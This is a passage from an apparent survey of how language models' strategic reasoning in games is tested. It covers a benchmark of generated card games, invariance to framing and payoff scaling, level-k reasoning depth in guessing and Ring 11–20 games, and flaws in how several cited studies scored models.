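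One of these games uses eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards, bets from a stack of 10 chips, and may pay to see one of the opponent's cards. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, but each king loses 3 points, so it is worth 10, less than a jack. A model that relied on the usual poker ranking would overvalue its kings.

Many random combinations of rules make poor games, so the program simulates each one with random players and rejects it if any of these conditions holds:

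- The players make more than ten moves each on average.
- One seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner.
- More than 40% of the conditions in the rules are nearly always true or nearly always false.
- More than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals.
- Some branch of the rules can never occur.

Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these for the benchmark by repeatedly adding the game least like those already chosen, but 34 of the 50 rulebooks still left out or misstated some detail. No model moved by more than one rank when the tests were rerun with corrected text, but anyone who generates games should expect such errors and check for them.

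They describe each game on five axes, which they measure by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models.

- **State space** is the number of distinct situations that players can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency** is how far the comparison between actions depends on the unseen cards and on what the players do later.
- **Opponent dependence** is how much the difference in payoff between actions varies from one opponent to another.
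- **Information** is how much a player who plans ahead loses by ignoring their own cards.
- **Precision** is the cost of choosing an action next to the best one, such as a slightly larger bet.

Despite its name, temporal contingency can be high in a game that requires no planning. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a one-move game in which the player guesses the result of a hidden coin toss. The better guess depends entirely on the coin, so the game gets the highest possible score.

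Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each consisting of a single deal. Every pair of models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so neither benefited from better cards. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below it. The order of the top few is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap. On the eight games most sensitive to temporal contingency, the gap between the best and worst models widened from 3.3 chips to 5.2.

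### What a fresh game leaves open

Shadarevian and colleagues say that a new game rules out a memorised solution but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge, which they want to measure. Their results suggest that this knowledge is broader than familiarity with poker. They predicted the models' strength on ten new card games before any match was played, and the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results was 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 for ten games without betting and 0.95 for the pooled results of six further games, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation.

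The stronger models' lead grew with a game's distance from Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of poker common in research. If these models were winning because they knew poker, their lead should have been greatest in the games most like it. However, once Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the five axes, distance made no clear difference to the lead.

Heuristics are harder to exclude, because a good one also works in new games. Deals where the three weakest models held weak hands accounted for 56% of their deficit against the top six, and the error that lost them the most was calling a bet with such a hand. A simple rule about weak hands could prevent that error without any model of the opponent, so much of the gap between weak and strong models could come from better heuristics. A tester could find out how much by entering a program that follows such rules into the same tournament.

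Games that a computer can solve allow a stricter comparison. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. Five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 24 of the solved games, they also checked individual moves from the tournament. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small model failed, but the games and the form of answer were also different.

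A model can break even against the equilibrium without playing it. In the 2×2 game from the first section, if Column plays column 1 with probability 2/7, Row wins 1/7 on average with either row. A model that always chose row 1 would break even, but an opponent who noticed could exploit it. The frontier models did not randomise in situations where the equilibrium requires it, and GPT-6 Astra nearly always gave the same answer to an identical prompt. In these games, though, an opponent could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting how GPT-6 Astra played in those situations.

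In these single deals, written reasoning about the opponent was not yet associated with higher winnings, and the gap between strong and weak models shrank as opponent dependence rose. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, which involves bluffing with a jack, and then played against Llama. A player who expected Llama to call would never have bluffed, but GPT-6 Astra did, and it lost six chips per bluff because Llama called every time.

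This is weak evidence that the models can't reason about opponents. They had no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were playing, so they had little basis for beliefs about their opponents. The games also offered little reward for such beliefs. Among the simulated players, choosing the best action against a particular opponent, rather than against opponents in general, gained almost nothing in any of the 50 games.

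Shadarevian and colleagues found that models played better when the prompt described their opponent's strategy. Language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against these strategies with or without the description. Models scored 0.72 chips per game higher with it. In five solved games, the researchers also scored play from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it (sampling error accounts for the excess over 1), while Llama scored 0.53 both times. The description would not have improved a remembered solution or a rule that ignores the opponent. GPT-5.4's improvement is therefore evidence that it worked out a response to the strategy, while Llama's unchanged score is consistent with a fixed heuristic.

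## Changing the wording and changing the payoffs

A tester can also alter a game in ways that don't change which action is best, such as renaming the actions, reordering the options, telling another story around the same payoffs, or multiplying every payoff by ten. A model that works out its best response should keep choosing the same action. If the tester instead changes the game so that a different action is best, the model's choice should change too.

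In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models could pass false-belief tests. These tests ask what a character believes after being misled, for example by a wrong label on a bag. Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character couldn't see inside.

Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number does not change which action is better, because it multiplies the difference between the two actions' expected payoffs by the same number. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting earns 5 − 3c more than cooperating, where c is the probability that the other player cooperates. With every payoff ten times larger, it earns 50 − 30c more, which is still positive for every c. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the difference unchanged.

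### Scoring invariance and sensitivity

To score invariance, the tester gives the model the same game many times under each wording and records the share of runs in which it chooses a given action. Invariance is one minus the largest difference in that share between any two wordings. To score sensitivity, the tester uses two games with the same actions but different best responses. Sensitivity is the share of second-game runs in which the model chooses the second game's best action, minus the share of first-game runs in which it chooses the same action. A model that always finds the best response scores 1 on both.

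A model that always defects has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and so does one that chooses by coin toss, apart from chance variation. *Same Game, Different Story* warns that a model can be invariant because it ignores the game. Sensitivity alone can also mislead, because a tester who changes the payoffs may also change the wording. If the new game uses its familiar action names, the model can recall the answer from those names.

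Chance alone lowers the invariance score. Suppose a model cooperates half the time under all five wordings, and the tester runs each wording 100 times. The largest gap between two wordings will be about 12 percentage points on average, so a perfectly invariant model will score about 0.88. Repeating the 100 runs of the original wording several times shows how large a gap to expect from chance.

Nie and colleagues measured invariance in their matrix games by rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant to them. After training, their model's error was below 0.06 in either case. Success rates on new matrices test sensitivity, because each matrix has its own solution.

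Two studies rescale the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) starts from payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 and multiplies them by factors such as 0.1. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) presents the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation, and argues that any systematic change in play must come from the model, since the incentives are the same. That is right, but the cause could be how the model reads numbers. Multiplying by 0.1 turns 6 and 2 into 0.6 and 0.2, and a model may read decimals less reliably than whole numbers.

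### Business partners and friends

*Same Game, Different Story* compares two stories with the same payoffs, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends who want a compromise. It reports an average robustness score of 0.783, where 1 means the story made no difference. The friends' story raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points.

The researchers calculated these figures from approximate cooperation rates that they read off charts in an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, who had tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. To be cautious, they then shrank every effect by an assumed 30%. Without the shrinkage, the results would be about 0.69 and 0.44. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only chance variation in the models' choices, not mistakes in reading the charts.

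The reconstructed rates are more informative than the averages. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant, and in the harmony game, where cooperating is dominant. The models are from 2023, so the rates show how the scoring works but are weak evidence about current models.

| Model | Dilemma, business | Harmony, business | Dilemma, friends | Harmony, friends |
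|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 9% | 19% | 32% | 43% |
| **GPT-4** | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| **LLaMa-2** | 3% | 86% | 91% | 100% |

In the business story, GPT-4 went from never cooperating to always cooperating when the payoffs changed, a perfect sensitivity of 1. In the friends' story its sensitivity was 0.01, because it cooperated in both games. A tester who used only one story would have concluded, depending on the story, that GPT-4 either followed the payoffs exactly or ignored them.

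GPT-3.5 was the most robust of the three, scoring 0.967 after the shrinkage, but its sensitivity was only about 0.1 in both stories. It mostly defected, even in the harmony game.

The robustness score also falls only slightly for moderate shifts. It divides the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, by the maximum possible divergence and subtracts the result from one. GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives about 0.05 before any shrinkage. GPT-3.5's rise from 9% to 32% gives 0.94, compared with 0.76 on the simpler invariance score defined above.

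### When a story carries information

Not every framing effect is an error, because a story can give evidence about how the other player will behave. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag (cooperate), but hunting hare is safer because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets the lowest payoff. Someone who expects a friend to cooperate more readily than a business rival has a good reason to cooperate with the friend. LLaMa-2's cooperation rose from 57% in the business story to 100% in the friends' story, which may have been a sensible response to a different belief about the other player.

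The same explanation fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best response to any belief about the other player's move. It fails even more clearly in Snowdrift, also called Chicken, where the best response is to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. If the friends' story makes the other player seem more likely to cooperate, GPT-4 has more reason to defect, yet its cooperation in Snowdrift rose from 0% to 99%. GPT-4 may have given weight to the friend's payoff, or the friendly words may have made cooperation more likely without any such judgement. Some evidence from inside models suggests that particular words can have this effect.

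To test invariance, a tester should use games with a dominant action or tell the player what the opponent will do. In other games, the tester has to check whether the new story gives the player a reason to expect the opponent to act differently.

### The same instructions in a different format

A prompt's format gives no information about the opponent, yet it can matter as much as the story. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model's instructions included a persona, a short description of a strategic player, and they tested matched versions of it in different formats. They had described this experiment earlier in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the earlier paper, the formats are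 a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list and a table, and the persona aims to maximise its payoff.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98% of moves when the persona was written in prose and in 23% when it was written in bullet points. The experimenters ran each condition 30 times, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced for each model.

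| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Framing of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Format of the record of past rounds** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Varying only the framing of the game would have made Claude Haiku 4.5 look almost perfectly invariant. For GPT-5.2, the effect of the persona's format also depended on the opponent. Against fixed programs, changing the persona from prose to bullets moved its cooperation by 27 points on average. When two copies of a model play each other, one's defection can provoke the other's, so a small initial difference can grow over ten rounds. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, the effect was smaller between copies than against fixed programs. Fixed opponents, or first moves alone, give a better measure of how the wording affects a single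 decision.

### Crossing names with payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the action names and the payoffs separately. They began with a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 4 each, mutual defection 2 each, and a lone defector 6 against the other player's 1. In one version they kept these payoffs but used the action names from Stag Hunt. In another they kept the Prisoner's Dilemma names but used Stag Hunt payoffs, with 6 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector. In the last they changed both, which produced an ordinary Stag Hunt. In the two mismatched versions, a model that recalls an answer from the names will recall the answer to the wrong game.

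The table shows average points when a model played a copy of itself and the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Sixteen rounds of mutual defection earn 32 points under either set of payoffs. Sixteen rounds of mutual cooperation earn 64 with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and 96 with the Stag Hunt payoffs.

| Model | Original | New names | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
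| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, thinking** | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
| **Mistral Large** | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |

The paper appears to have swapped the captions for "new names" and "both new". It reports totals as high as 96 in the renamed game for models that almost always cooperated, but mutual cooperation can earn at most 64 with that game's payoffs. The table above lists the totals under the condition whose payoffs fit them.

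Georgousis and colleagues take the scores of 96 for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 as evidence of genuine sensitivity to incentives. But these models cooperated in every round of both the original game and the new one. Their scores rose because cooperation was worth more points under the new payoffs, and a model that always cooperates with its copy would get the same score. Claude Sonnet 4 did change its play, from defecting throughout the original game to often cooperating under the new payoffs, although Georgousis and colleagues count it among the less stable models.

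Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large both scored higher with the Stag Hunt payoffs when the actions had their Stag Hunt names. We would expect this if the names helped them recall how to play. The evidence is weak because their scores in the mismatched version varied widely between runs.

DeepSeek-R1 mostly defected in all four versions, but this isn't clearly a mistake. If the other player cooperates with probability c, then with the Stag Hunt payoffs, cooperating earns 6c + (1 − c) = 1 + 5c on average and defecting earns 4c + 2(1 − c) = 2 + 2c. Cooperating is better only if c is above 1/3, so a player who thinks c is lower than that should defect in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

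Fixed opponents didn't solve the problem in this study. Against one program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from about 30 points to about 93 when the payoffs changed, a score possible only if both sides cooperated in nearly every round. But the program had also gone from almost constant defection to almost constant cooperation. A model that only copied its opponent's last move would have improved similarly.

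Georgousis and colleagues also altered Rock-Paper-Scissors, raising the stake from 1 point to 3 when Paper meets Rock. Many models still played the three actions about equally often. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) reported a similar result for an older model, which answered an altered Rock-Paper-Scissors much as it answered the ordinary game.

This change shifts the equilibrium towards Scissors, the only action that can neither win nor lose 3 points. If the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then Rock earns s − 3p on average, Paper earns 3r − s, and Scissors earns p − r. These are equal when r = p and s = 3p, so in equilibrium each player chooses Rock and Paper one time in five each, and Scissors three times in five. Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift towards the higher-reward actions as a sign of adaptation,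 but a model that played more Paper because of the larger reward would be easier to beat.

Total points don't reveal this failure unless the opponent exploits it. Two players who choose at random break even, just as two equilibrium players do. An opponent who always played Paper against random choices would win (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over the 24 rounds the models played.

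Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, build a cleaner set of games by assigning the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders to make a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Snowdrift game, a Stag Hunt and a harmony game. They present each game in six stories and leave out its name. The dominant action changes from defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperating in the harmony game, although both games use the same four numbers.

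Lorè and colleagues used this design to study how often models change their action between rounds. When two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, played the harmony game without exchanging messages, both changed their action after every round in 591 of 600 games, although one action always had the higher payoff. A model that does this chooses each action half the time whatever the payoffs, so it gets the same two scores as a player that tosses a coin. Checking the order of the moves as well as the averages would reveal the difference.

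### Failing and passing for other reasons

A model may fail because it misread the payoffs. The tester can check by asking, in a separate conversation, what each player gets for each pair of actions. A tight output limit may also cause failure. Georgousis and colleagues report limiting all models to 50 output tokens, which leaves little space for the step-by-step reasoning they requested in some prompts. A model may also follow a default, such as cooperating with anyone described as a friend, even though it can find the best response when asked for it directly. Finally, the tester may have made a mistake, since a software error has already reversed one framing result.

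Framing affects people too. *Same Game, Different Story* cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. People can still reason strategically, so a framing effect doesn't prove that a model can't. It does count against the claim that the model was computing its best response on that occasion, and we would expect it from a model that imitates people.

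Passing both tests doesn't show that a model is calculating, either. It could choose the action whose row contains its largest possible payoff. This rule always succeeds in a game with a dominant action, because each payoff in the other row is smaller than the payoff in the same column of the dominant row. GPT-4's perfect sensitivity in the business story is therefore consistent with this rule.

Telling the model what its opponent will do allows a stricter test. It fixes the model's belief about the opponent's move, so a new story can't justify a different choice. The table compares the best response with two simple rules, using the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift payoffs from Lorè and colleagues' study.

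| Game and opponent's stated action | Best response | Choose the row with the largest payoff | Copy the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag Hunt, cooperates** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Stag Hunt, defects** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Snowdrift, cooperates** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Snowdrift, defects** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Looking for the largest payoff gives the right action in two of the four cases, and so does copying the opponent. A model that gets all four right across several wordings, and when the actions' names and order are varied, can't have been following either rule.

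## Measuring how many steps a model reasons about its opponent

When a prompt states the opponent's move, the model only has to compare payoffs. Usually, though, it has to predict that move, and the opponent may be trying to predict the model's. Level-k reasoning, a theory of play from behavioural economics, divides this mutual prediction into numbered steps. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player does the same assuming everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, a player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels.

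### The guessing game

Economists often measure levels with the guessing game, also known as the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore picks 2/3 × 50 = 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2 and a level-3 player picks 14.8. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium.

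People rarely pick 0. The students in Nagel's 1995 experiment averaged 36.73, and new participants in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) suggested 36.56 on average. Early chatbots showed no sign of strategic reasoning in the three-player game used in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), where ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude 2 both picked 50.

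In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave five later models 16 versions of the game taken from earlier experiments with people. Each model answered each version 50 times. The table shows average guesses in two-thirds games against three types of opponent: undergraduates, people with low scores on a test of cognitive reflection, and people with high scores on it.

| Model | Undergraduates | Low scorers | High scorers |
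|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini** | 22.24 | 23.86 | 19.38 |
| **GPT-4o** | 22.01 | 30.44 | 8.60 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 16.22 | 27.88 | 8.48 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 14.86 | 24.92 | 0.38 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 2.80 | 23.10 | 0.46 |

The undergraduate game copies Nagel's, and every model guessed far lower than Nagel's students did. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models assume more sophisticated opponents than people do. Guessing lower did not always bring a model closer to winning, though. Nagel's students guessed 36.73 on average, which makes the winning number about 24.5. GPT-4o would have come close to that, but Llama would have been further from it than the average student. Llama's low guesses could come from recall as easily as from many steps of reasoning, because 0 is also the textbook answer.

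All five models guessed lower against the high scorers, as we would expect if they were responding to a belief about their opponents. But a model could get the same result by following a rule of picking lower numbers against cleverer people. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so the model may have been imitating a low scorer instead of responding to one.

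The estimated level also depended on the wording. When the researchers presented the game as a television contest with stones, GPT-4o's average guess against people at a game theory conference fell from 20.52 to 7.64. This raised its estimated level from about 2 to between 4 and 5, although the rules and opponents were the same.

With only two players, choosing 0 is never worse than choosing another number. If the players choose a and b, the target is two thirds of (a + b)/2, which is below the midpoint between a and b, so the lower number always wins. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' 500 answers in the two-player versions, and it classified none of them as explaining this. However, Kader and Lee (2025) found in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's o1 played the two-player game almost exactly as a fully rational player would.

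### Why estimated levels vary

Winnings are a poor measure of how deeply a player reasons about its opponent. *CHBench* gives an example in which a player who chooses at random earns 3 on average, while an opponent who predicts this and plays the best response earns only 0.5. Researchers therefore usually estimate which mixture of reasoning levels best explains a model's choices.

Kader and Lee measured how many steps six models reason about their opponents in three games, using 100 answers or sets of answers per model. They first checked whether each model understood the rules and could choose the best response when told the other players' moves. Two models almost always failed the second check in one game, so the researchers excluded them from that game. The second check separates a model that can't work out a best response from one that can but assumes its opponents reason only a little.

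In the standard guessing game, the average number of reasoning steps, estimated with the cognitive hierarchy model, was 4.42 for o1, 4.00 for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking switched on and 0.86 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude 4 Sonnet runs from 0.00 to 4.23. In the money request game, where people mostly choose 18 or 17 (levels 2 and 3), o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet often played at level 0 or at random, so a model that reasons several steps ahead in one game may not do so in another.

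Kader and Lee also replaced two thirds with four thirds, so the numbers rise with each step, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9, and then to the maximum of 100 at level 3. This takes fewer steps than the usual game, yet o1's estimate fell to 0.95 and the other five models' estimates fell to 0. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly read about versions in which the numbers go down. People's estimates were low in both versions (0.00 and 0.36) but did not fall, which fits this explanation.

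Other studies disagree about how deeply models reason:

- Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models and found that o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned most deeply. Longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.
- *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* placed its models between levels 0 and 1 in the guessing game, below people.
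- *CHBench* estimated average levels between 0.4 and 1.3 for six models. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first under the level-k model and third under the cognitive hierarchy model. When GPT-4o could first discuss the game with another copy of itself, its level-k estimate fell from 1.10 to 0.60.

One reason for the disagreement is that an estimated level depends on both how many steps a model can compute and how many it expects its opponents to take. A model that can compute ten steps should still play at level 2 if it expects level-1 opponents. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that most models stopped at level 3 or 4 in the guessing game when free to choose, although many could go further when asked. OpenAI's o3 usually played at level 2 against a human but went straight to the equilibrium against an expert or another language model.

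Third, the model may retrieve a level without computing it. For example, it could answer 22 because its training data includes the claim that good players choose about 22. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* treats this retrieval as a separate mode.

### When different depths lead to the same action

Even if a model always computes its choice, the choice may not show how many steps it took. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games in *CHBench*, every player from level 1 upwards defects, so nobody can tell level 1 from level 10.

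In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) describe the same problem in a division game that an earlier study used to measure reasoning depth. In their simplified version, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response is always to claim whatever the other player leaves. Suppose there are ten coins and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player then claims three, and a level-2 player claims seven, just like the level-0 player. The level-0 and level-2 claims always match, because taking the remainder twice returns the original claim.

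Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a game to give a different action at every depth from 0 to some maximum K, which they call level-K distinguishability. K is limited in any game with a finite number of actions, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat an action. In the guessing game with whole numbers, for instance, the guesses at levels 9 and 10 both round to 1.

Anyone can check before running a test whether each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used a six-by-six matrix game without a story, to avoid games that models might have read about. If level-0 players choose at random, the row player's best actions at levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A. The best action at level 7 is F again, so this game can't identify depths of reasoning beyond level 6.

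### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar built a new game to meet the condition. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player earns their own number, with a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number and a separate bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and chooses 20. Players at higher levels expect both neighbours to be one level below them.

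| Level | Expected from both neighbours | Best response | Payoff | Subtracting three each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| **1** | 20 | 17 | 17 + 10 = 27 | 17 |
| **2** | 17 | 14 | 14 + 10 = 24 | 14 |
| **3** | 14 | 11 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 11 |
| **4** | 11 | 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 8 |
| **5** | 18 | 15 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 5 |
| **6** | 15 | 12 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 2 |
| **7** | 12 | 19 | 19 + 3 = 22 | – |
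| **8** | 19 | 16 | 16 + 10 = 26 | – |
| **9** | 16 | 13 | 13 + 10 = 23 | – |
| **10** | 13 | 20 | 20 + 3 = 23 | – |

Through level 3, each player does best by going 3 below the neighbours. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to choose 11, so going 3 below them would earn 8 + 10 = 18. Choosing 20 earns 20 without a bonus, and choosing 18 earns 21 because it collects the smaller bonus. The best response therefore jumps up by 7, from 11 to 18, and jumps by 7 again at levels 7 and 10. At level 10 it returns to 20, the level-0 choice, so the game distinguishes only levels 0 to 9.

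These jumps matter because a model could extend the pattern from the first few steps without working out the rest. A model that kept subtracting three would choose 8, 5 and 2 at levels 4 to 6, and none of these numbers is correct at any level. A cleverer rule could still work, since the correct numbers repeat in a cycle of ten, but the first three steps do not reveal that cycle.

Zhang and Sarkar's other three games, which are altered versions of well-known ones, lack this safeguard:

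- **Modified 11–20.** Each player asks for 50 to 70 and receives it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for asking 1 less. The sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- **All-Pay Auction.** Both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10. The higher bidder wins 12, and each gets 6 in a tie. The sequence is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
- **Nash Demand.** Each player demands 1 to 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand gets 80% of its amount and the higher gets nothing. The sequence falls by one from 20 to 11, then drops to 9.

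In these games, a model that works out the size of one step and multiplies that by the level gets nearly every answer right. It would get wrong only the last step in Nash Demand.

### Playing against a stated level

The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. The prompt described the opponent's level in one condition, and the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves in the other. Each model played 20 trials per game at each depth and setting. Zhang and Sarkar left out depth 10 in the Ring game because the correct choice there, 20, is also the level-0 choice.

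The table gives the range across the four models when the past moves are at the clearest of three settings. "Within one" also counts answers one level too high or too low.

| Game | Level stated, exact | Level stated, within one | Past moves, exact | Past moves, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modified 11–20** | 49.0–91.0% | 95.5–99.5% | 80.5–90.5% | 81.0–90.5% |
| **All-Pay Auction** | 54.0–92.5% | 95.5–100% | 10.0–18.0% | 77.5–89.5% |
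| **Nash Demand** | 49.0–88.0% | 89.0–94.0% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6.0% |
| **Ring 11–20** | 41.1–86.7% | 80.6–98.3% | 55.0–65.6% | 56.1–71.1% |

When the prompt stated the level, the models' answers mostly matched that level or were one level off. The Ring results are the best evidence that the models computed the steps, because the correct answers for neighbouring levels in Ring differ by 3 or 7. A number picked at random from 1 to 20 would be within one level of the correct answer only 15% of the time.

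Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all the lowest exact scores, playing one level too low from depth 5 onwards. Its written steps were correct best responses, but it took too few of them. This may not reflect a limit on how deeply it can reason, because the prompt's wording also changed at depth 5. Up to depth 4, the prompt described the opponent's sophistication in words, and from depth 5 it gave the level as a number. Claude may have played at the stated level instead of one above it. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth.

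For the higher levels, the prompt also defined level 0 and explained that each level best-responds to the one below. The model therefore had to follow the given procedure without deciding how deeply the opponent would reason. The results show that these models can compute long chains of best responses when asked.

### Inferring the level from past moves

In the other condition, the prompt included no information about levels, and accuracy varied enormously between games. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply and unevenly when models have to infer depth from an opponent's play. Much of this drop may come from how they scored the answers.

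The program deliberately made the opponent's past moves noisy by drawing each one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × u), where u is the move's payoff against the level below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A larger λ makes the best response more common, and the least noisy setting was λ = 10. But the scoring key was based on an opponent that always played its level exactly, and the best response to the noisy opponent can differ from the move in the key.

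By this formula, a level-5 opponent in the All-Pay Auction bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. The answer key gives 6 as the correct bid, which earns about 3.0 on average. Bidding 7 earns about 3.9, because it also beats bids of 6. The key is also one too low for every other opponent from level 1 to level 8, and much too low for level 0, whose past moves were uniformly random. A player who always maximised expected payoff would therefore match the key for only one of the ten opponents (10%) and be within one level for nine (90%). The models matched the key 10–18% of the time and were within one level 77.5–89.5% of the time.

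The key is even further off in Nash Demand. A level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41% of the time and otherwise usually demands a little less. The key's answer is to demand 18, which earns 0.8 × 18 × 0.41, or about 5.9. Demanding 15 earns about 10.5. The models' near-zero scores in this game are therefore compatible with sensible play.

Zhang and Sarkar report that, in the modified 11–20 game, the models identified the level-9 opponent almost exactly but asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, where the answer key gives 50. They describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice. But asking for 70 is the better choice against this opponent, who asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 therefore earns an average of 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68.3, while asking for 70 always earns 70.

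The explanation fits the Ring game less well. A player who maximised expected payoff in that game would match the key for only four of the nine opponents (44%), but the models matched it more often. They may sometimes have responded only to the opponent's most common move.

A fairer score would compare each answer with the best response to the 30 moves the model saw. Zhang and Sarkar released these histories, so other researchers could recalculate the results. The beliefs models wrote down at the clearest setting mostly agreed with their moves, but that doesn't show the beliefs were right. Until someone rescores the answers, the evidence that models form the right belief about an opponent without prompting is much weaker than the evidence that they can act on a belief they are given.

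## Testing whether a model learns from its opponent's play

In a repeated game, a model can form a belief about its opponent from the opponent's earlier moves, and the best action in a later round depends on how that opponent has played. The training data may contain the game's rules and plenty of advice about it, but it almost certainly doesn't contain the exact sequence of moves in a given match. With two actions per player, ten rounds can unfold in more than a million ways (4¹⁰).

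However, a model can react to past moves without learning anything about the opponent. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, regardless of what happened earlier. It appears in standard textbooks on the subject.

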